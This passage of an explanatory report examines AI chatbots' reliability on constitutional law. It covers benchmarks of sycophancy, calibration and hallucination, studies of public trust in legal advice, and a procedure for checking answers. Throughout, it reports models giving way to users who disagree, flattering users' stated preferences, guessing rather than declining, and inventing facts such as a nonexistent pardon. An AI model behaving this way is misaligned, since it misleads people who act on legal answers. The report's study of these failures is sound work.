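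| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

When shown their own earlier answers, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek stuck to them to some degree, as the researchers had expected, but all the Claude set-ups did the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer five times as often when the argument came from a user who disagreed with it. The facts and the type of argument were the same, so most of that increase looks like giving way to the user. Suttle and Lillis also attribute it to sycophancy.

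The test did not include a reply that objected without giving an argument, so it can't show how many of Claude's changes depended on the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the other end of the table, changed its answers so rarely that ordinary variation between repeated answers could explain the changes.

The problem largely disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the two-sided trials, where its decisions depended on the advocate about as little as GPT-5.1's did. With two parties, there is no single user to agree with. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found a similar contrast outside law. Models accepted an argument more often when a user raised it as a rebuttal than when they saw it beside the original answer and had to choose between them. A user who asks a chatbot to weigh two arguments together is therefore less likely to get mere agreement than one who presents an objection as their own.

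### What a reversal reveals about the merits

When a model reverses its answer to a settled question, how far to trust the new answer depends on how often the model also abandons right answers. Suppose the first answer to a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of being right, and the user argues for the opposite without knowing the law. If the compliant model described earlier changes its answer, the first answer still has a 73% chance of being right (0.48 ÷ 0.66), compared with 50% if the stubborn model changes its answer.

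A chatbot's refusal to change its answer is also only modest evidence that the answer is right. If the stubborn model keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 80% to about 86%. The chatbot's response would be more informative if the user argued only after finding a real mistake, but then the mistake itself is the evidence. A user who cites *Trump v. Slaughter* can read the decision, and the chatbot's agreement is no further evidence of what it says.

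A reversal on a contested question suggests that the model's answer was not firmly fixed, and perhaps that the objection deserves attention. It doesn't make the second answer better than the first. Coan and Surden ask which answer a judge should then treat as the model's real conclusion. The judge could keep the first answer or allow only the arguments in the parties' briefs, but Coan and Surden find both rules arbitrary.

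## Stated confidence and how readers judge it

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. The warning is useful only if it appears mostly on doubtful answers, and current models often answer factual questions they cannot get right. The public may not make up for this by being more careful. In one set of experiments, people were at least as willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice as on a lawyer's.

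### Tone, stated probability and reliability

A chatbot's confident tone is a matter of style and doesn't show that its answer is right. It sounds about as confident applying the Third Amendment to a governor as it does giving the president's minimum age. The minimum age is certain, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus firmly gave opposite answers to the Third Amendment question.

A user can also ask the chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, and it may reply that it is 90% sure. The model produces that number by predicting likely text, as it does the rest of the answer, and not by directly measuring its own certainty. The number can also differ from the probabilities the model uses to pick words. For example, a model could give "No" a 60% chance as its first word and then write that it is 95% sure the answer is no.

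Reliability is how often answers of a given kind are right. Measuring it requires comparing them with known answers. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches reliability. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 legal questions and says it is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of the other 50. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 35 of the first group are right, it is overconfident about those answers by 20 percentage points.

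Researchers often combine the gaps into one figure, the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

In the overconfident example, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

A model can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. A chatbot that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions and always gave its confidence as 50% would have a calibration error close to zero, but its answers would be useless.

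The measure also needs right answers to compare against, which contested questions lack. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure that presidents cannot pardon themselves, nobody can check the number unless the Supreme Court rules. A model's consistency doesn't show how sure it should be either. Claude 3.5's forecasts of split appeals, for example, were stable but often wrong.

### Overconfidence in the models of 2023

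Dahl and colleagues measured calibration in the four models they tested on American court decisions. They extracted a confidence score for each answer, sorted the scores into ten groups and compared each group's confidence with its share of right answers. The calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2.

All four models were overconfident, GPT-4 by about 19 points on average and Llama 2 by about 42. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so a reader who relied on its confidence would have been misled more. Few members of the public would have seen a confidence score, because chat apps do not normally display one.

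The models' confidence was a less reliable guide to their accuracy on more complex tasks and on cases from lower courts, where the models also made more errors. It was also a poor guide when a question had many possible answers, such as who wrote an opinion, because the models named famous judges too often.

Dahl and colleagues found that the models of 2023 were imperfect at predicting their own errors. Those models are long out of date, so the study's numbers are of historical interest. The study also explains why calibration matters to developers. If a model's confidence reliably fell when it was about to make something up, they could train it to hold back those answers.

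### How often current models guess

Newer tests measure whether models decline to answer when they don't know. The best known is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date.

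The models had no web search or other tools. They were instructed to answer only if confident, because declining was better than giving a wrong answer. Another AI model graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising faulty ones.

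The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to them instead of declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

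Readers can easily mistake these percentages for overall error rates. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model got right minus the percentage it got wrong, from which the overall error rates can be estimated. The table includes Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test with 79% of answers correct, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column ignores partially correct answers.

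| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Right, when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to get wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it must have answered more than 65% of the questions correctly. It hallucinated on 59% of the rest, which is at most about 21% of all questions.

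The last column comes closest to measuring how far a reader can trust an answer once the chatbot has given one. Gemini 4 Argon does best on that measure, but it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined most of the rest.

A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. In the original 2025 test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable models. But it got only 16% of the questions right, which means it got about 22% wrong, so fewer than half of the answers it gave were correct. Free plans tend to use small models like this one, so their users have particular reason to look at accuracy as well.

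### Why models guess

Jackson and colleagues repeat an earlier research finding's explanation that most tests of AI models reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses none, a model should always answer, however unsure it is. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering and none by declining, so it should answer only when *p* is above 50%.

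Even under this rule, a perfectly calibrated model would give some wrong answers. Of the questions it answered with 70% confidence, it would get 30% wrong, and all of those errors would count toward the hallucination rate. A high rate is therefore evidence that a model tends to guess, but it doesn't measure calibration directly.

The 50% threshold is also too low for many legal decisions. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the chatbot should answer without a warning only when it is more than 90% sure. The shop owner who might pay for a lawsuit over her window signs is probably closer to that ratio than to the equal harm and benefit the test assumes.

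More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at its high reasoning setting, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at the medium setting. Two results for one model are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that ChatGPT's "Think" button will make it admit ignorance more often.

AA-Omniscience is weak evidence of how often a free chatbot guesses on a constitutional question. Free plans don't use GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis ran both at their highest effort setting. Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when the October results came out. Law is one of six fields in the test, and the questions are deliberately obscure, whereas many people ask about famous cases that even weak models know. Free chatbots can often search the web, which should reduce guessing, but few users tell a chatbot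 to decline unless it is confident, and without that instruction it may guess more. The rate for a free chatbot could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Whose legal advice people would act on

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) used three online experiments with 288 people living in the United Kingdom to test how members of the public judge legal advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered all of them, as did lawyers who specialized in those areas and had not seen ChatGPT's replies.

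In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Only half of them saw a label naming the source of each answer. A second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people.

| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
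| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people did not know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. The preference was small, half a point in the first experiment and about a quarter of a point in the second, but statistically significant both times. When the source was labelled, the difference was not significant. The evidence that the labels changed people's preferences is weak, because the test for that effect only just reached significance.

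The labeled version is closer to ordinary use, since someone who types a question into ChatGPT knows where the answer comes from. People in that group trusted the chatbot about as much as they trusted the lawyers, unlike people in some medical studies that Schneiders and colleagues describe, who marked a chatbot's advice down. The unlabeled version is more like reading a post or an email whose author pasted in a chatbot's answer without saying so.

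In the third experiment, 110 other people judged on a six-point scale whether each answer came from a lawyer or a language model, and they did better than chance. Different people took part in each experiment, so the results don't show whether people who recognize a chatbot's advice still prefer it. Someone who was good at spotting ChatGPT's style might have trusted it less.

Schneiders and colleagues measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, so a preference for ChatGPT was not necessarily a mistake. Some of the published answers suggest, however, that following ChatGPT could leave people worse off. When a homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber, ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that those rules do not restrict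 its material or color unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a lawful fence.

Another person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name as if the law existed and described an offense of causing an obstruction. The lawyer said that the notice presumably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section covers. ChatGPT's reply was more direct than the lawyer's, which began with a doubt about what the question meant. A reader without legal training could easily mistake the lawyer's caution for a lack of knowledge.

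The experiments used one model from 2024 and did not cover constitutional law. The lawyers worked unpaid and had been asked to be brief, so their answers may have been less polished than advice to a paying client. The participants also had nothing at stake, and people may be more careful when the legal problem is their own.

Schneiders and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 45% of people said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice. The share varied by subject, from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. The survey is more than two years old and measured expected rather than actual use. It also covered everyday legal problems, and people may be more or less willing to ask a chatbot about those than about the Constitution.

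### The invented pardon

After President Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter on December 1, 2024, the television commentator Ana Navarro listed earlier presidents who had pardoned relatives. She wrote that Woodrow Wilson had pardoned his brother-in-law, "Hunter deButts". No record exists of such a pardon or of such a brother-in-law. When readers objected, Navarro told them to take it up with ChatGPT.

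The rest of her list was accurate. Bill Clinton pardoned his half-brother Roger, and Donald Trump pardoned Charles Kushner, his daughter's father-in-law. These two true examples probably made the false one easier to believe, and the precise, unusual name made it look like something from an archive. Like the unlabeled group in Schneiders and colleagues' study, readers of the post were not told that part of the list came from a chatbot.

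The same week, *Esquire* withdrew a column that falsely claimed George H. W. Bush had pardoned his son Neil. It is unclear whether a chatbot was involved in the error.

Neither mistake affected the constitutional point. Article II does not stop presidents from pardoning relatives, so Biden's power to pardon his son did not depend on what Wilson had done. The examples were meant to show that the pardon was not unusual, and Clinton's and Trump's pardons were enough for that.

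### The filing in Harvard's case

In April 2025, Harvard University sued the Trump administration for freezing more than $2 billion in research funding. An anonymous filing in the case cited chatbot output on whether the president could hold office.

That question usually arises under section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from office people who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the Supreme Court held that states cannot enforce section 3 against candidates for federal office, but it did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection. A chatbot could therefore state the holding confidently, but a plain yes or no on whether section 3 disqualified him would go beyond what the Court decided.

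The filing cited a chatbot's confident answer as if it were a source, which added nothing to the legal argument. When a filing cites a case, even an invented one, a judge can look it up and see whether it supports the claim. A chatbot's statement has no legal authority of its own, and its wording may partly reflect what the person asking hoped to hear.

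## How to check an answer

A chatbot's answer has no legal authority, so checking it means finding and reading the constitutional text or court decision behind it. Anyone can do this for free on most constitutional questions. Asking the chatbot more questions can expose weaknesses in its answer but can't confirm the law, because the replies come from the same model that may have got it wrong.

### A procedure for non-lawyers

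Suppose someone asks whether the police may search the phone of a person they have just arrested. The chatbot replies that they need a warrant and cites *Riley v. California*, 573 U.S. 373 (2014). A reader can check the reply in seven steps.

1. Decide whether the text settles the question, precedent settles it, or judges still disagree. This one sounds like a matter for precedent, but a first guess can be wrong, so return to it after step 6.
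2. Read the clause. The Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" but does not mention phones, so the rule must come from court decisions. Check whom the clause restrains, too. The First Amendment limits the government, so it does not stop a private employer from punishing an employee's speech.
3. List each legal claim and its authority. The reply might claim that the police need a warrant, that emergencies are an exception, and that courts will exclude evidence from an illegal search. If it cites *Riley* only for the first claim, the other two have no authority yet. You can ask the chatbot for a case, but treat its suggestion as a lead.
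4. Open each case. The citation gives the volume (573), the series of printed reports (U.S., for the Supreme Court) and the first page (373). Compare the name, court and year with those in the chatbot's answer.
5. Find the passage and see which opinion it belongs to. Search for five or six consecutive words of any quotation, then look at the top of the page, where the Supreme Court prints the author's name on concurrences and dissents.
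6. Look for later decisions that overruled, narrowed or extended the case, starting with the Supreme Court's most recent ones.
7. Read an explanation by someone who did not rely on the chatbot and preferably has no stake in the answer. If it conflicts with the chatbot's answer, go back to the case.

Steps 4 and 5 catch invented cases, invented quotations, citations that don't support the claim, and dissents presented as holdings. In this example, *Riley* supports the chatbot's main claim, but it also allows searches without a warrant in some emergencies. A reply that the police can "never" search a phone without a warrant would therefore fail step 5.

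The hardest part for a non-lawyer is telling a holding from a remark in passing. Supreme Court decisions usually begin with a syllabus, a summary in which the paragraph starting "Held" is a good guide to the ruling. The Court's staff write the syllabus, which is not part of the opinion, so quotations should come from the opinion itself. A rough test for any sentence is to imagine the court had said the opposite. If the case would still have come out the same way, the sentence is probably not part of the holding.

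### What the free tools can establish

| Tool | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution Annotated | The text of a clause, its history, the leading cases and known open questions | Anything courts have decided since the last update |
| Supreme Court's website | The wording of recent decisions, who joined each opinion, and whether a case is pending | How lower courts apply a decision |
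| CourtListener's citation lookup | Whether a citation leads to a real decision | Whether the decision supports the claim or is still good law |
| CourtListener's list of citing decisions | Which later opinions mention the case | Whether they followed it, unless the reader opens them |

Congress's research staff write the Constitution Annotated, which explains the Constitution clause by clause. Its *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), for example, quotes the amendment, describes wording that Congress rejected, and lists questions the amendment leaves open. The website also has a table of Supreme Court decisions that the Court later overruled. The site's explanations are not binding, and its entries, like a chatbot's training data, can be out of date.

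The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. People can look up one citation at a time on its older lookup page, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024). A newer service, built for use by software, checks whole documents. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* puts the database at about 18.1 million citations and explains that a citation may match one decision, several or none. For instance, "1 H. 150" matches both an Ohio case and a Hawaii case because more than one series of reports is abbreviated "H."

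A "not found" result is suspicious but doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the case, because the database may lack it. The lookup doesn't cover statutes or law journals, and it needs a volume and page number. New Supreme Court decisions have no final page number at first, so a reader has to find a case like *Trump v. Barbara* by name or docket number. A match can also mislead if the chatbot attached an invented name to a real citation. For example, 576 U.S. 644 leads to *Obergefell* whatever the chatbot called the case.

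Like CourtListener's lookup, CiteCheck AI is free and checks only cases. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial in which the tool caught the fake citations but also marked some valid ones as invalid because of differences in citation style. The reviewer preferred these false alarms to missed fakes.

It is harder to find out for free whether a case is still good law. Lawyers pay for services such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which flag decisions that later courts reversed or criticized. CourtListener has no such flags, according to *Is CourtListener Reliable?*, an article by the legal software vendor Vaquill. The article gives the example of *Chevron*, a decision on the powers of federal agencies, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. A reader would have to open the later case to learn this. Many public law libraries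 let visitors use one of the paid services for free, so a trip is worthwhile if a lot depends on one case.

### Neutral and opposite wording

Asking a question in neutral words guards against an answer that merely agrees with the user. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much wording matters by asking 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat and whether to rent or buy. The models could reply only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

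On average, the models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Agreement rose by an average of 24 points when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. It rose by 48 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free ChatGPT users get.

These figures imply that the models often told people with opposite preferences that both were right. After the increase, the models agreed with users about 72% of the time, averaged across the two options. So if one user prefers Luna and another prefers Willow, at least 44% of the time (0.72 + 0.72 − 1) the models will tell both that their own choice is better.

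When the question ended with "right?", GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than with the neutral question, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" increased agreement in nearly every model, so sounding unsure is no protection. On factual questions, though, Seo and colleagues found that a hesitant opinion had the least effect of those they tested. The difference may come from the subject, or from models treating "maybe?" as asking only whether the choice might be better. Leaving the opinion out is simplest.

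Even neutral wordings of a question can produce different answers. When Parikh's question named both options, the average share of yes answers fell to 31%, and when it asked "Should I go with Luna?", the share rose to 71%. The shop owner with signs in her window could ask, "Is a town's ban on signs in shop windows constitutional, unconstitutional or unsettled?" That wording names every possible answer and favors none. Parikh's questions had no right answers and the models could not explain their answers, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for legal questions.

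A user who wants the chatbot to assess an argument is better off not presenting it as their own. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research in which models agreed more with first-person claims than with third-person claims. "Some people argue that the ban is valid" is therefore safer than "I think the ban is valid". It is also safer than attributing the argument to a named professor, because models give extra weight to sources that sound credible.

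The next check is to ask the opposite question in a fresh conversation. The shop owner could ask once why the ban might be valid and once why it might be invalid, to see whether the chatbot's account of the law changes with the direction of the question. A fresh conversation keeps earlier messages from influencing the reply, and turning off the chatbot's memory keeps out stored facts about the user.

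A conflict between the two replies may be due to chance, and two matching replies may repeat the same outdated rule.

### Opposing arguments and assumptions

Asking for the strongest argument against an answer can reveal a dispute that the first reply left out. Coan and Surden found one this way when they asked for other perspectives on the Third Amendment. Asking for the best argument on each side in one message is better than presenting an objection as your own, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much steadier when it weighed two sides than when a user disagreed with it.

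Checking an answer by asking the chatbot for the opposing argument can make settled law look uncertain. If asked, a chatbot will write a persuasive argument that states may punish flag burning, although the Supreme Court has rejected that argument twice. Readers can ask the chatbot which courts or judges have accepted the opposing argument, then look up the opinions it cites to see whether they are dissents.

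A user can also ask, "What facts and legal points does your answer assume, and which of them would change it?" This may expose a false premise or a loaded description, such as "illegally" in a question about a police search. The evidence for this check is indirect, because Bhalla and Gligorić's experiment reduced sycophancy by asking models to imagine the opposite assumption, not to list their own.

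A chatbot asked to list its assumptions can leave out the one that makes its answer wrong. For example, one that wrongly treats it as fact that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell* is unlikely to list her dissent as an assumption.

Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic is less reliable. It backfired with some models in the same experiment, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that it may also make a model worse at changing its answer when it should.

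### Supplied text and a second model

A chatbot relies less on memory when the relevant part of a court's opinion is pasted into the chat. A reader can ask it to answer from that text and quote the words that support each claim, then search the opinion for those words. This checks for invented quotations and for citations that don't support the claim, and it can correct a mistake about what the case decided. In Molfetta and colleagues' test on European law, every model scored higher when given the right documents.

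Misleading documents lowered every score in the same test, so the choice of text matters. A user who pastes in an overruled decision may get a faithful summary of law that no longer applies. Part of a dissent pasted in without its heading may produce an answer that treats the losing argument as the ruling. A long opinion may not fit within a free plan's limits, so the user has to choose an excerpt, and the chatbot can't detect what was left out.

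Asking a second company's chatbot the same question detects errors that only one of the two makes. If they disagree on a settled question, at least one is wrong, and the reader knows which point to look up. This check works better if the second chatbot isn't shown the first one's answer, because chatbots often accept another chatbot's mistaken reasoning.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the models tend to make the same errors. If each model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If they always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time, the same as an answer from one model.

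Models probably share many errors, since their training text overlaps and their searches can return the same pages. The two models in Coan and Surden's simulation, for example, agreed with each other and then both abandoned every answer. If two chatbots cite the same case, the reader still has only one case to read, and the court's opinion is better evidence than either reply.

### Lessig's questions about super PACs

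In November 2023, the legal news site Above the Law published screenshots of a conversation about super PACs between ChatGPT and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who campaigns for limits on money in politics. Super PACs are committees that can raise unlimited money to influence elections if they spend it independently of candidates. The site's article, *Harvard Law School Professor Finds ChatGPT Invents Fake Law* (2023), reports that ChatGPT's reasoning accurately reflected the case law but its opening answer "didn't quite hold up", and that Lessig followed up on the mismatch.

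A reader needs no legal knowledge to look for this kind of mismatch, only to compare the first sentence of an answer with the reasons below it. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Above the Law guessed that the current rule had confused ChatGPT because it made no sense under pre-2010 constitutional law. Another possible cause is that the training text contains a lot about limits on contributions to candidates, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976).

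The underlying question is whether the government may limit contributions to super PACs. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" but does not mention campaign money, so the answer must come from court decisions. Above the Law lists four claims in ChatGPT's explanation, and each needs its own legal authority.

| Claim | Authority to open | What checking shows |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs have no contribution limits | *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010) | Correct for federal elections, but an appeals court made the rule |
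| They cannot coordinate directly with candidates | Federal statute | Correct, though CourtListener's citation lookup does not cover statutes |
| They must disclose their donors | Federal statute, which *SpeechNow* upheld | Correct, though donors can hide behind other groups |
| Some state laws differ | The law of each state | A state may have a limit that courts have blocked |

A chatbot could easily cite the wrong case for the first claim. *SpeechNow*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ended the limits on contributions to super PACs, but many people credit *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which concerned spending. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not ban corporations from spending independently on elections. According to the FEC, the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, the appeals court held that limits on individuals'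 contributions to the group SpeechNow violated the First Amendment. The group planned to accept money only from individuals, so a chatbot that cites the case for corporate donations goes beyond what the court decided.

The opinion is on the court's website. In it, the D.C. Circuit (2010) explains that it heard the constitutional issues en banc, meaning with the full court instead of the usual three judges. Reading it also corrects a small error about dates. The Supreme Court decided *Citizens United* on January 21, 2010, and the appeals court decided *SpeechNow* nine weeks later, on March 26. Lessig (2026), in *If not now, when?*, and the Bangor Daily News (2025) both put the gap at three months.

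Lessig's article also shows how a search for a quotation can fail. It quotes Justice Kennedy as writing in *Citizens United* that independent expenditures "do not corrupt or create the appearance of corruption". Kennedy's words were that they "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". A search for Lessig's version would find nothing, even though the two versions mean the same thing. It is worth searching for a shorter phrase, such as "appearance of corruption", before deciding that someone invented a quotation.

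Checking for later decisions takes more care. The Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow*, according to the Bangor Daily News, and Lessig counts five other federal appeals courts that followed it within three years. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down some campaign finance limits in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*. Those limits covered what political parties could spend in coordination with candidates, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026) explains. A reader who saw only a headline about coordinated spending might wrongly conclude that super PACs could now coordinate with candidates too. The decision also overturned a 2001 precedent, so looking up that citation will still turn up a real case, but one that has been overruled.

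The direct challenge to *SpeechNow* comes from Maine, where voters approved a limit on contributions to super PACs in 2024. A federal trial court permanently blocked the limit in July 2025, holding that *Citizens United* rules out such limits, according to *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* from the U.S. Chamber, a business group that had filed a brief against the law. *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026) reports that the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard arguments in the case on July 29, 2026. Anyone checking this question needs to look for that court's decision.

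According to a notice from the State of Maine, the First Circuit affirmed an order on July 11, 2025, that blocked a campaign finance law on political spending by companies with foreign government owners. The super PAC case involves a different law and appears under its own heading in the same notice. A hurried reader, or a chatbot working from a fragment of the page, could wrongly conclude that the court had already ruled in the super PAC case.

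Lessig is a good source for the strongest opposing argument, but a poor choice for an independent explanation because he is an advocate in this dispute. He accepts the reasoning of *Citizens United* on its own terms. He argues that independent spending cannot be part of a corrupt bargain because the law treats spending coordinated with a candidate as a contribution and limits it. He faults *SpeechNow* for extending this reasoning to people who give money to the spender. Federal law does not stop a donor from coordinating with a candidate, so a large gift to a super PAC could be part of a bargain even if the super PAC never speaks to the candidate.

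The courts that follow *SpeechNow* reason that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does a gift that pays for it. By Lessig's account, the trial judge in Maine accepted that such gifts do corrupt but still found that *Citizens United* prevented the state from limiting them. The *Legal Memo* (2025) from Equal Citizens, which publishes with Lessig, concedes that most appeals courts reject the group's view. This concession is good evidence of the current law because it goes against the group's interest.

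A good answer would therefore be that the federal government cannot limit contributions to super PACs under current appeals court rulings, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point and a case from Maine could change the law. A chatbot that answers only "no" gives the current rule but leaves out where it comes from, and one that answers only "yes" presents Lessig's position as if a court had accepted it.

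The rest of the 2023 conversation is weak evidence about ChatGPT's legal judgment. Lessig then gave ChatGPT evidence of corruption, and Above the Law saw potential in the chatbot's ability to use new input to improve its reasoning. The Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law School Professor Finds ChatGPT Invents Fake Law* (2023) described ChatGPT as more forthright and astute than most justices about the tensions in campaign finance law. But a model inclined to agree with its user could have given the same replies. To tell the difference, someone would have had to start a new conversation and argue the other side equally well.

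### A third term through the vice presidency

Could someone elected president twice become vice president and then return to the presidency if the president died or resigned? The question applies to Donald Trump, among others, and people may reveal which answer they want when they ask it. One chatbot might say that the Twelfth Amendment forbids this, and another that the Twenty-second Amendment leaves a loophole. A reader can compare both answers with the amendments themselves, which take only a few minutes to read.

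The Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, begins, "No person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, ends by saying that no person "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" is eligible to be vice president. The answer depends on whether someone who can't be *elected* president is therefore *ineligible to the office*.

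The text of the Twenty-second Amendment clearly forbids electing anyone president a third time. The Constitution Annotated explains that the amendment's wording bars only election, so it would not stop a twice-elected president who was already vice president from succeeding to the presidency. The remaining issue is whether such a person can become vice president at all.

Supporters of the loophole can point to the amendment's drafting history. Congress considered a version under which a former president could not "be chosen or serve as President" again or be eligible to hold the office, but it adopted one that bans only election. The National Constitution Center's *The 22nd Amendment and Presidential Service Beyond Two Terms* describes an argument by the scholar Bruce Peabody and a co-author that the amendment bars only reelection. On that reading, a twice-elected president is still eligible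 for the office and can return to it without being elected president.

Other scholars argue that the Twelfth Amendment closes that route. In ordinary English, a person whom the Constitution bars from being elected president is ineligible for the job. The purpose of the Twenty-second Amendment also supports this reading. The Constitution Annotated quotes a 1947 House report that refers to a custom "that no President should have more than two terms in that office". That custom concerned how long a president serves, and a return through the vice presidency would break it. But the report accompanied a version of the amendment with broader wording than Congress adopted, so it is weaker evidence of what the final text means.

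A summary's wording can unintentionally favor one side of a constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure* reports that the Twelfth Amendment extended the "qualifications" for president to the vice presidency. Many readers would take that word to mean age, citizenship and residence, which would favor the loophole, but the amendment's phrase, "constitutionally ineligible", could cover more. The same report states that vice presidents who take over can win two elections if they served "less than two years" of their predecessor's term. The Twenty-Second Amendment's limit of one election applies only to those who served more than two years, so someone who served exactly two could also win twice.

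A reader can confirm the words of both amendments, the wording Congress rejected and the scholars on each side, but not what "ineligible" means here, because no court has decided that. The Constitution Annotated notes that the Twenty-second Amendment has never been applied. A plain yes or no from a chatbot is therefore an opinion, so the reader has only arguments to weigh.

The user can still test the chatbot by asking the opposite question or trying a second model, but here the conclusions matter less than whether each reply quotes both amendments accurately and reports the disagreement.

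A follow-up question is whether a twice-elected president could return to the presidency by succession as Speaker of the House, who is next in line after the vice president. According to the Constitution Annotated, neither amendment covers this. The federal succession law lets only people "eligible to the office of President under the Constitution" take over, so the same dispute about eligibility arises.

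### When to consult a lawyer

This procedure is enough for someone who wants to understand the news, write an essay or win an argument. It can establish what a court held, but is much less reliable for predicting how a judge would apply the law to one person's facts. People should talk to a lawyer if the police want to question them, if they face a criminal charge, or if they could lose a home, a job, custody of a child or their immigration status. They should also do so before filing a lawsuit, signing away a claim or breaking a law to challenge it. If the shop owner would face daily fines for keeping her signs up, she needs legal advice before she relies on the First Amendment.

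Deadlines are another reason to check an answer, because a person can lose a valid constitutional claim by waiting. Federal civil rights lawsuits against state and local officials use the state's time limit for personal injury claims, often two or three years but only one in some states. State law may also require notice of a claim against a town within a few months. A chatbot's answer may explain *Castle Rock* correctly but omit both deadlines.

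People who cannot afford a lawyer may still be able to consult one. A court must appoint a lawyer for a criminal defendant who faces jail and cannot afford one. Legal aid offices and law school clinics take some civil cases for free, and civil liberties groups sometimes take constitutional ones. Bringing a list of the chatbot's claims and the cases the reader has opened can make a short consultation more useful. Anyone facing a charge is safer giving the details only to a lawyer, because the law generally protects the confidentiality of that conversation but not of one with a chatbot.
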